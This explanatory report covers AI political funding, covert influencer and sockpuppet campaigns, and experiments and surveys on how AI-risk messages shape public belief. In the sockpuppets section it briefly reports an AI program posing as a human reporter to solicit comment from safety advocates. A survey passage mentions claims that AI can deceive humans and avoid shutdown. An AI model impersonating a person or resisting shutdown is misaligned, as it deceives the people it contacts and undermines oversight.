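OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among Leading the Future's largest donors. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that they gave in a personal capacity and that no outside political group speaks for the company. Leading the Future also counts Palantir executives among its supporters, but Palantir denied having funded either group.

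Public filings support OpenAI's denial that it provided funding, since they name the Brockmans and not the company. Its denial of "any other support" is harder to defend, because Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, reportedly helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he has no part in its daily work or decisions. According to Obsolete, the head of Build American AI also referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter in June, which OpenAI continued to deny. The message alone does not prove that the company paid, because he may have been referring loosely to Brockman's money, as people in Washington often do.

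### Sockpuppets and invented reporters

A sockpuppet is an account that uses a false identity to hide who is behind its messages. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Tyler Johnston linked two such accounts on X to the same political network. Johnston is from the Midas Project, the watchdog whose study of the September backlash was not neutral.

The account "Doomers are dumb" appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in Nevada. It posted ordinary memes until October, then switched to AI around the time Build American AI began to campaign publicly. Its main opponent was "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have left his job to warn people about AI and started posting about it on the same day as "Doomers are dumb".

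If the link is right, one network paid both for mockery of safety advocates and for a fake safety advocate who was easy to mock. The fake advocate, Jonathan Doomer, claimed that the apocalypse was less than twelve months away, called AI's supporters "organic drone[s]", and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to damage their data centres' cooling. Anyone who took him for a real campaigner would have got a false idea of what campaigners say. The matching dates make it likely that someone coordinated the two accounts. They are weaker evidence about who paid, because many people took up AI politics that autumn.

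In another case, the network partly confirmed the connection. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email from Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter at the news site The Wire by Acutus, asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that Chen was an AI program and that the site had links to Targeted Victory, a consultancy central to Leading the Future's operation. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen had also contacted the campaign group in February about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

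Leading the Future replied that it had not known of the site, that an outside contractor working for it appeared to have used the site without permission, and that it had dismissed the contractor. PauseAI went beyond the evidence when it wrote in its summary that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI. The apparent link is indirect, through a contractor for a committee that OpenAI's president funds.

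The industry's opponents also face claims of hidden funding. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* traces the idea that China pays Americans to oppose data centres, which has spread among wealthy investors "despite a lack of evidence". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* does document a small foreign operation, in which covert accounts tried to amplify worries about energy prices and data centres. OpenAI found no sign that the posts spread much beyond the accounts themselves. This finding is more believable because OpenAI needs data centres and so had reason to exaggerate foreign interference.

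### Following the links

The largest known influencer operation was discovered through web addresses. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November 2026 that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. The report attributes at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. The articles defended sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, attacked "AI doomers", or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke".

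The method works because firms like Urban Legend pay creators for each click or other action, so they need to track whose post brought in each reader. When someone clicks the shortened link in a creator's post, the browser goes first to an address at mycreator.studio that contains a code for the creator and the campaign, and then to the article. The reader doesn't notice, but anyone who records the redirects can see the intermediate address. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, found over 8,000 posts whose links took this route, most of them on subjects other than AI.

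He then had to show that mycreator.studio belonged to Urban Legend's system. In 2022 WIRED had identified another address the firm used, exc.to. A creator who confirmed having a contract with the firm had posted exc.to links, and those links had also passed through mycreator.studio. Many of the newer links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and any that listed another source also listed Urban Legend. An archived copy of the firm's software from December 2023 contained the firm's terms for paying creators. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred tracked links advertised for recruits with a referral link to the firm.

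Together, these facts make Urban Legend's role very probable, but it is less certain that any particular person earned money. A creator whose followers ignored the link may have received nothing, and the terms in the archived software could have changed since 2023. These uncertainties are presumably why the report says "likely".

The evidence is weakest on who ordered the campaigns. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to David Sacks. But an adviser can benefit from a campaign that his group didn't pay for. TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* reports that the investigation found no conclusive evidence that Nvidia was involved and couldn't establish that either political group had financed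 every campaign. Nvidia and the two groups did not respond to requests for comment, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

TechRadar also reports that the creators together reached about 14 million followers. This figure is the sum of their follower counts, so it counts a person who follows five of them five times and includes followers who never saw the posts.

Three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, so someone may have used the same hidden method to spread warnings.

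Some of the linked articles also appear to have been advertisements, so checking them would not always have helped a suspicious reader. Four of the five articles from the site Trending Politics were filed as sponsored. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as articles, published an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

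Investigators had less evidence about the source of the January 2026 posts, which shared a typing error and attacked a bill to review exports of advanced chips. Model Republic suggested that a firm called Influenceable was responsible because several of the accounts had real or apparent ties to its earlier campaigns. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* calls this a "reasonable guess", which is about right, since the evidence is past associations and there was no tracking code.

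### Election advertisements that leave out AI

Both sides spend far more on elections than they are known to spend on influencers. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates in the November 2026 American midterms. Koltai works for Bellingcat, an investigative group that asks its readers for donations.

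Leading the Future's network has received $125 million from the Brockmans, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. On the other side, Public First Action, which wants safety regulation, has received $40 million from Anthropic. Both pass money to committees that each address one party's voters.

| Committee | Voters it addresses | Money received |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democrats | $20 million from Leading the Future |
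| American Mission | Republicans | $20 million from Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $15.4 million from Public First Action |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million from Public First Action |

Think Big told voters in Utah that a Democratic candidate had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both advertisements. The committees in favour of regulation also supported candidates from both parties, with one advertisement for a Republican in Texas and another for a Democrat there. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that advertisements from both networks commonly didn't.

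A voter who watches one of these ads learns nothing about AI and can't tell what the donors want from the candidate. Techdirt's *Don’t Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that political committees get part of their influence from their names, and few people would guess from the name that Defending Our Values gets its money from an AI company. Transformer makes a similar complaint about both networks. It mocks Build American AI for calling its mailing list "grassroots" when it built the list mostly with paid advertisements, and it notes that Public First Action campaigns against "Big Tech" with money from Anthropic, then worth $380 billion.

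The law also lets part of each network hide its donors. Super PACs have to name their donors, so those of Leading the Future are on record. Public First Action is registered as a "social welfare" organisation, so it doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute over paid messages became more serious early on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives.

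Lehane and others in the industry blamed the attack on inflammatory language from "doomers". They had some grounds for this. A Substack account in the suspect's name had discussed existential risk and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He had also reportedly written 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional war on thinking machines. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

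If the accounts are his and the allegations are true, fear of extinction was probably part of his motive. We still wouldn't know which messages, if any, influenced him, or whether he would have become violent without them. Many people have read the same book without attacking anyone. Most of the Reddit and Instagram users who cheered the attack were from outside the AI safety community, and the journalist Brian Merchant attributes such reactions to anger at unaccountable billionaires. Within two days, police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect, and police released them while the investigation continued.

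The most openly violent post in the record comes from the Jonathan Doomer account. Two weeks before the attack, it answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". If Lorenz and Johnston are right about the account, people connected with the super PAC blamed their opponents for the kind of language their own network was producing. But the timing does not show that the suspect saw the post.

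A forecast and a threat are different kinds of speech, though the argument often treats them as the same. "AI could kill everyone" is a claim about the world, and it doesn't become false because a violent person believes it. A picture of a rifle with a threatening caption isn't evidence for or against that claim. Safety advocates can be asked to avoid threats without giving up forecasts, but as Transformer acknowledges, a listener who completely believes the forecast may see violence as a lesser evil.

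### Whether viewers notice who paid

Platforms and regulators rely heavily on labels such as "ad" or "sponsored", but many paid posts have none. Five music influencers told NPR that they often take money to promote songs without disclosing it. The Mozilla Foundation had earlier found that political organisations were paying TikTok influencers, and that TikTok did not actively enforce its own disclosure rule.

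People often miss the label on a paid message. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a news page on which one article was an advertisement, and varied the wording and position of its label. Fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising. More people recognised it when the label used plain words such as "advertising" rather than vague ones, and when it appeared in the middle or at the bottom of the text rather than at the top. In a second experiment, which tracked eye movements, many people never looked at the label at the top. Those who recognised the advertisement tended to think less of it.

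Naming the donors can matter more than labelling the message. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout and colleagues found that a political attack advertisement worked better when it came from an unknown group than when it came from the rival candidate, presumably because viewers had no reason to distrust the group. The advantage disappeared when the researchers told viewers who the group's donors were. This suggests that a neutral name such as Build American AI benefits its sponsors, and that Strahle's original label, which read "ad" without naming the sponsor, left out the more useful information.

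Neither experiment involved AI or short videos. A spoken sponsorship message in a YouTube video is harder to miss than small print above an article, so viewers might recognize the sponsorship more often. They could recognize it less often on TikTok, where people scroll past in seconds.

### What a payment is evidence of

Sponsors rarely need to pay anyone to lie. The music influencer who charges up to $400 told NPR that she only promotes songs she enjoys and "would post about anyway". She may be sincere, but the payment still affects which of those songs her followers hear. Sponsors of messages about AI can likewise find people who already agree with them and pay for more of their videos.

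ControlAI would presumably have sponsored a warning whether the latest research was alarming or reassuring, so the existence of the video is almost no evidence about the size of the danger. An experiment described in the video can be evidence, because ControlAI's money did not determine its result, and a viewer can look it up. The same reasoning applies to Build American AI's script. The sponsor wants less regulation whatever China does, so hearing the message from ten influencers should worry a viewer no more than hearing it once. China may nevertheless be catching up. IBTimes UK describes a narrowing American lead, which supports part of the script. To judge the rest, a viewer would have to find out whether the rules that Leading the Future opposes would slow American companies down, which the script does not address.

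## Experiments on what AI risk messages do to beliefs

Sponsors pay for messages about AI because they expect them to change what people think. People who choose to watch a warning may already have been worried, so to measure its effect, researchers run experiments that randomly assign people to different messages. The groups differ at the start only by chance, so the message is the likely cause of any later difference in their answers. Only a few researchers have done this for AI risk. The largest project tested the complaint from some critics that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms.

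### Do extinction warnings distract people?

The distraction argument is that readers, donors and legislators have limited attention, so the more they hear about extinction, the less they will do about harms that are already happening, such as biased software and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so takes attention away from present harms.

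Worrying about extinction from AI might not make people care less about AI bias. They could take the time from an unrelated issue, or become more suspicious of AI in general and so care more about bias too.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. All participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts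 would differ between groups in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one person in four moved up one point.

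If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
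| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four values below 0.05. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

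Only the first row passes the test, and it counts against the distraction argument, because the extinction headlines made people rate AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harms. The best evidence for the argument is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, but it just misses the threshold and didn't reappear in the third experiment. Calculating from the p-value reported there gives a probable range of −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, which rules out a fall as large as the earlier one. The abstract states that extinction narratives raise concern about catastrophe "without diminishing" worries about immediate harms, while the results section more cautiously describes the effects on immediate harms as mixed.

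The University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that respondents are much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. The ratings support a narrower claim, that respondents thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Because people can worry about a risk they think is unlikely, the difference in likelihood ratings doesn't show that respondents worried more about present risks.

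The experiments also don't recreate the competition for attention that the distraction argument depends on, because the researchers asked participants about each kind of harm and nobody had to choose which one to think about. The results show that fear of extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias or job losses when asked about them, but not what people would read about, give money to or mention to a politician after a year of headlines about extinction.

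### Money and laws

The distraction argument can also be about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the argument but accept that discussing only imaginary future systems could distract people if the discussion also played down current harms.

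The evidence on institutions is observational, because researchers can't randomly assign countries to hear warnings about extinction. In late 2023 an AI governance worker, who acknowledged leaning towards the safety advocates, examined whether that spring's warnings had drawn attention away from current harms. Several events suggested they had not. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $1.33 million over three years, after giving it $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ten American foundations then announced more than $200 million for work on current harms. The main evidence that the warnings had drawn attention away was the British government's AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk were about existential risk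 or closely related subjects.

These facts make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms unlikely. They can't show how much support there would have been without the warnings, since ChatGPT had made every kind of AI work more attractive to donors. Grants also take months to arrange, so any loss might have appeared only after 2023.

Arvind Narayanan, who helped name the normal-technology view, wrote when Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out that he had been wrong to think AI risk messages distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thinks the argument has also failed for institutions, because groups working on safety and groups working on present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are reluctant to cooperate.

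### An evening at Harvard

Five headlines convey little of any argument. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard University heard the case for an hour from someone who has spent years making it. Kestin and Soares (2026) report the audience's beliefs before and after in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after, attendees answered an anonymous poll on the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

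About 180 people came, and 89 answered both polls. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most of them (54) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer in the second poll and 6 gave a lower one. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
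|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The beliefs of people new to the subject shifted most, and nobody who claimed expert knowledge shifted upward. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive, but the paper acknowledges that two people out of ten are too few to show this. Experts may also have already heard the arguments.

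Kestin and Soares write that the event "produced" the increases, but they had no control group. Politeness is a likelier explanation than outside news, because little could have happened in an hour. People who have just listened to a speaker may guess which answer he hopes for and feel pressure to give it, and anonymity only partly removes that pressure. Of the 129 people who took the first poll, 40 didn't take the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the average rise is too high.

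Another problem with the comparison between newcomers and experts is that attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who had changed their minds might have underestimated how much they knew before, and those who hadn't might have overestimated it. Either error would produce part of the pattern in the table.

The size of the shifts is also approximate, because attendees chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. A move from 59 to 61 per cent therefore counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41 to 59 counts as no change. This is also why the median jumped from 50 to 70 per cent while the average rose by only 6 points.

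People who attend a weekday evening talk about a book with that title are not typical. In a 2023 survey that asked a similar question, the median AI researcher put the probability at 5 per cent. Soares also gave the talk, wrote the book, co-wrote the study and runs an organisation that warns of extinction. The paper states all of this and prints the full questions, so readers can judge the method. A post claiming that a Harvard audience put the chance of extinction at 70 per cent would omit who attended, the other outcomes in the question and the assumption that nobody intervenes.

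Asking people whether a message changed their minds is a weaker method. Wilson, an advocate of public education about AI risk, had 100 people read about catastrophic risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards 79 per cent said they were more concerned, and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. At Harvard, attendees gave an estimate at the start and again after an hour, and only a third raised it. The audiences differed, but asking people whether they changed their minds may also lead them to say they did.

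### The case for jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction is the wrong subject for campaigners who want people to act on their concern, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They all want catastrophic risks reduced, so their disagreement with other safety advocates is about tactics.

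Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons. People defend themselves against reminders of death, often by dismissing the message. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will improve itself within months feels unrealistic. And people remember and care about things they can connect with their own lives, which is difficult with an event that has never happened. The researchers took these ideas from work on other subjects and admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

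Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey by Seismic of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Sixty per cent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 per cent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. As an issue, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60 per cent worried about losing control of AI, and others in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely.

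In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. The simplest way to score such choices is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

A message that people choose as best and worst equally often scores zero. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, those about inequality and mental health scored lower, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

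This method ranks messages against each other but can't show whether any of them works. The lowest-ranked of the 18 messages might still persuade many people, or the highest-ranked hardly anyone. The survey had no control group and measured people's opinions of the messages, not what they did afterward. Three messages are also too few to separate the effect of a theme from the effect of its wording. One sentence about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero. The weapons results also don't fit a simple contrast between near-term and catastrophic risks, because mass death is a catastrophe too.

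The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the results it was worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web summary, repeats the abstract's claim. So does *Messages, frames and messengers*, a post by a communications specialist who wants to build on the research.

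People also don't always respond best to the messages they say they prefer. The LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes an experiment in which researchers showed advertisements for local Extinction Rebellion talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users. Urgent commands to attend worked better than polite invitations, although people in earlier focus groups had preferred the invitations.

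### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, sought funding on Manifund for a more direct test. Its proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to show people messages about different AI harms and measure whether they then sign a petition or join a campaign. The Lab wanted to help AI safety campaigners. Its founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust.

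*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports a March 2026 experiment in which the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a maximum of 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who acted. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

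The founder's account isn't always careful. According to the post, Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe that concern as steady. The founder also compares a PauseAI protest in London that drew about 300 people with a Pennsylvania petition against a data centre that got over 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two messages.

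If the founder reports the trial correctly, two teams using different methods in different countries both found that messages about extinction did badly at moving people to act. This is the best evidence for the near-term strategy. The teams don't agree on which theme should replace extinction. Jobs came first in the American test, which didn't include the environment, but came well behind the environment in the British one.

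Extinction messages changed beliefs in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but such messages can change beliefs without producing action. In two other large experiments, chatbots tried to change people's attitudes on various subjects or persuade them to sign petitions and give to charity. The researchers found no evidence that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Campaigners who want signatures therefore can't rely on opinion questions to choose their message.

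### Should advocates lead with the risk they fear?

Some safety advocates reject the strategy of emphasizing near-term harms, even if it wins more signatures, because they think people should hear about the risk the speaker actually fears. If an advocate wants a law to prevent extinction but talks only about jobs, the public can't judge the advocate's real reason. If the omission comes out later, it also supports opponents' claim that these groups have a hidden agenda.

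Another objection is that people alarmed about a particular harm will accept a solution to that harm. If parents campaign against chatbots that encourage self-harm, a company can fix its chatbot and keep building more powerful systems. Advocates of a halt add that stopping the most advanced systems would help with narrower problems too, since it would give governments time to deal with unemployment.

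Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about nearer harms to lead to broader rules. Anger about a teenager's suicide could produce safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. They concede that a campaign could instead end with age limits on chatbots, and that industry could dismiss the subject as a moral panic. Following their advice means choosing which true things to say by their effect, as the people who run curated accounts do, but it does not require lying, because job losses and harm to children are real concerns.

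The best message may depend on the audience. The founder who advises against opening with extinction also says ControlAI used that message to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support safety measures. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote before Coxon's resignation post, which was about death and coincided with a sharp rise in AI's salience.

The near-term strategy assumes that people who become concerned about jobs or children will later support controls on superintelligence. Hoes and Gilardi's published analysis focuses on the reverse, whether extinction headlines change how people rate present harms. Researchers could test this assumption, and settle part of the dispute, by showing people a message about jobs and then measuring their support for rules that only make sense as protection against catastrophe.

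### Optimistic messages and different messengers

Companies that want public support for AI also commission message tests. *Persuasion with Precision: Winning the AI Argument in the UK* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy that advises large companies, reports a randomised test on 2,004 British adults. A fairly modest promise about AI was more persuasive than dramatic visions of a transformed society, across age groups and political divides. Teneo and Seismic want opposite things from the public, but both concluded that the most dramatic version of their own side's message was not the best one to use.

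The advice on storytelling is less consistent. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends stories about people and analogies that are easy to picture, such as AI systems that earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. It also warns that messages can be too vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a plain statement of the risk did better than emotional storytelling in messages about jobs and children. People also disliked their therapist message, which was a vivid story about one person.

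These tests all compare different wordings, but the speaker might matter as much. The communications specialist who wrote about Seismic's research found no organisation that trains trusted non-experts, such as doctors or religious leaders, to talk about AI risk. The specialist predicts that better communication would shift opinion modestly, by between a few points and the low teens. A fair test of messengers would keep the words the same and change only the speaker. A survey showing that people trust doctors wouldn't be enough, because people may not trust doctors' views on superintelligence.

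### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments show people one message without an opposing one. Online, a person who reads that AI could kill everyone may see a post mocking "doomers" a minute later.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, two American political scientists, studied what happens when frames compete. They describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = (value₁ × weight₁) + (value₂ × weight₂) + …

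Each value is how good or bad a person considers one aspect of the issue, and each weight is how much that aspect matters to them at the moment. A frame works mainly by changing the weights. In an invented example, someone rates the dangers of AI at −8 and its benefits at +6, and gives each a weight of one half. Their overall attitude is the weighted sum, −1. A warning that raises the weight on danger to 0.8 and lowers the weight on benefits to 0.2 changes the attitude to −5.2. A reassurance that does the reverse changes it to +3.2. Experiments that each showed only one of these messages would find a shift of about four points, but a person who saw both would return to −1 if the weights went back to one half each.

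For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave people different combinations of arguments about limiting the growth of cities. In earlier tests, people had found preserving open space a strong argument for limits and higher housing costs a strong argument against them. A strong argument on its own moved opinion, but two strong arguments on opposite sides left people close to the opinions they would have held anyway. Repeating a weak argument didn't make up for its weakness, and a weak argument sometimes backfired when it was set against a strong one.

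One-sided experiments can therefore overstate a message's effect in a live debate, where people may hear both sides. They overstate it less for people who follow only safety advocates, or only a newsletter enthusiastic about AI, since these people also hear mostly one side. Experiments can also understate an effect. By 2024 many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants, including the control group, had probably already seen headlines about extinction, and the first such headline may affect a person's beliefs more than later ones.

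The Harvard event is the closest of the AI studies to a test of competing messages. Kestin raised counterarguments with Soares, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. But Soares could answer each one, and nobody on stage argued the opposite case. The event also had no comparison groups that heard only the talk, only the objections or nothing, so Kestin and Soares can't tell how much the objections reduced the talk's effect. Hoes and Gilardi had warnings, reassurances and a control group, but each participant saw only one kind of headline. They could have tested competing messages by adding a group that read both.

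### How long the effects last

The AI studies described here measured beliefs soon after people encountered a message, so they can't show whether the effects last. Research on other political subjects suggests that how long effects last depends on the kind of message. Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomised when and where a Texas governor's television advertisements ran, and found that a large effect on voters mostly vanished within about a week. Alexander Coppock and colleagues (2018) had people read newspaper opinion pieces, and found that roughly half of the effect remained a month later. A full argument may have a longer-lasting effect than an advertisement because it gives readers reasons they can remember.

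The order of messages also matters. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages no longer cancelled out when people received them at different times instead of together. The most recent message usually had more influence because the earlier one's effect had faded, except among people who had formed a firm opinion when they read the first. A poll taken in a week of alarming AI news may therefore reflect the latest message more than a settled view.

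At Harvard, the newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. They might have kept their new opinions after reading an optimistic post, or they might have returned to their old ones more easily than the others. Kestin and Soares could have found out by polling the same people again a month later.

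## Surveys of whom people trust on AI

Most of the message experiments didn't vary the speaker, so they can't show whether people would believe a warning more readily from a professor than from a chief executive. Pollsters have asked people directly whom they trust on AI, but they define trust differently. Some ask whose guidance people would follow, some ask who should make decisions, and others ask whether companies will behave responsibly. A person may believe what a senator says about AI and still doubt that Congress can write a good law.

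### Scientists, companies and government

Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The most trusted sources included university AI researchers, international bodies, nonprofit AI researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five respondents trusted nobody. This answer was most common among people who had never used AI (35 per cent), but 30 per cent of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact also gave it.

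The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey in which 69 per cent of respondents said they would most trust AI researchers and international bodies. This figure combines three answers, so it isn't comparable with the figure for any single source. One of the three is researchers at nonprofits, a group that includes some safety advocates.

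Bryson Gillette also found that people who scored higher on its test of AI knowledge wanted stricter rules. But the test counted "yes" as the correct answer to whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Safety advocates often make these points, so people who follow those advocates would tend to score higher. This may explain part of the link between knowledge and support for rules.

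Scientists also came first in a poll with different backers. Morning Consult asked 1,501 American adults online between 27 and 30 May 2026 how far they trusted various groups to make decisions about AI (Washington AI Network, *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Fifty-four per cent trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some", compared with 47 per cent for the general public, 41 per cent for state governments and 36 per cent for Congress.

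The network reports only that 13 per cent trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot" and 34 per cent "not at all". The 13 per cent excludes people who answered "some", so it isn't comparable with the scientists' 54 per cent. If 24 per cent answered "some", the executives would rank above Congress. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Build American AI, the group behind the influencer campaign about China. The network offers the full results only to journalists.

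Scientists did well in older surveys too. In 2024 the public relations firm Edelman asked people whom they trusted to inform them about innovations. Fortune (2024) reports that scientists and people's own peers both scored 74 per cent, ahead of chief executives (51), journalists (47) and government leaders (45). An earlier GovAI report on American opinion (2019) found the most trust in universities and the US military, but it asked who should build AI, which requires different abilities from explaining it.

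Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It asked how much confidence they had in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (Pew Research Center, 2026). Sixty-seven per cent had little or no confidence in the government, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies.

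The wording of such questions affects the answers. In Pew's survey, 21 per cent had no confidence at all in US companies. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports a 2026 poll by Gallup and Bentley University in which 31 per cent said they did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly. "Businesses" includes any shop or bank that uses AI, and Pew also asked about developing AI. The ten-point difference therefore doesn't show that trust fell between the two polls.

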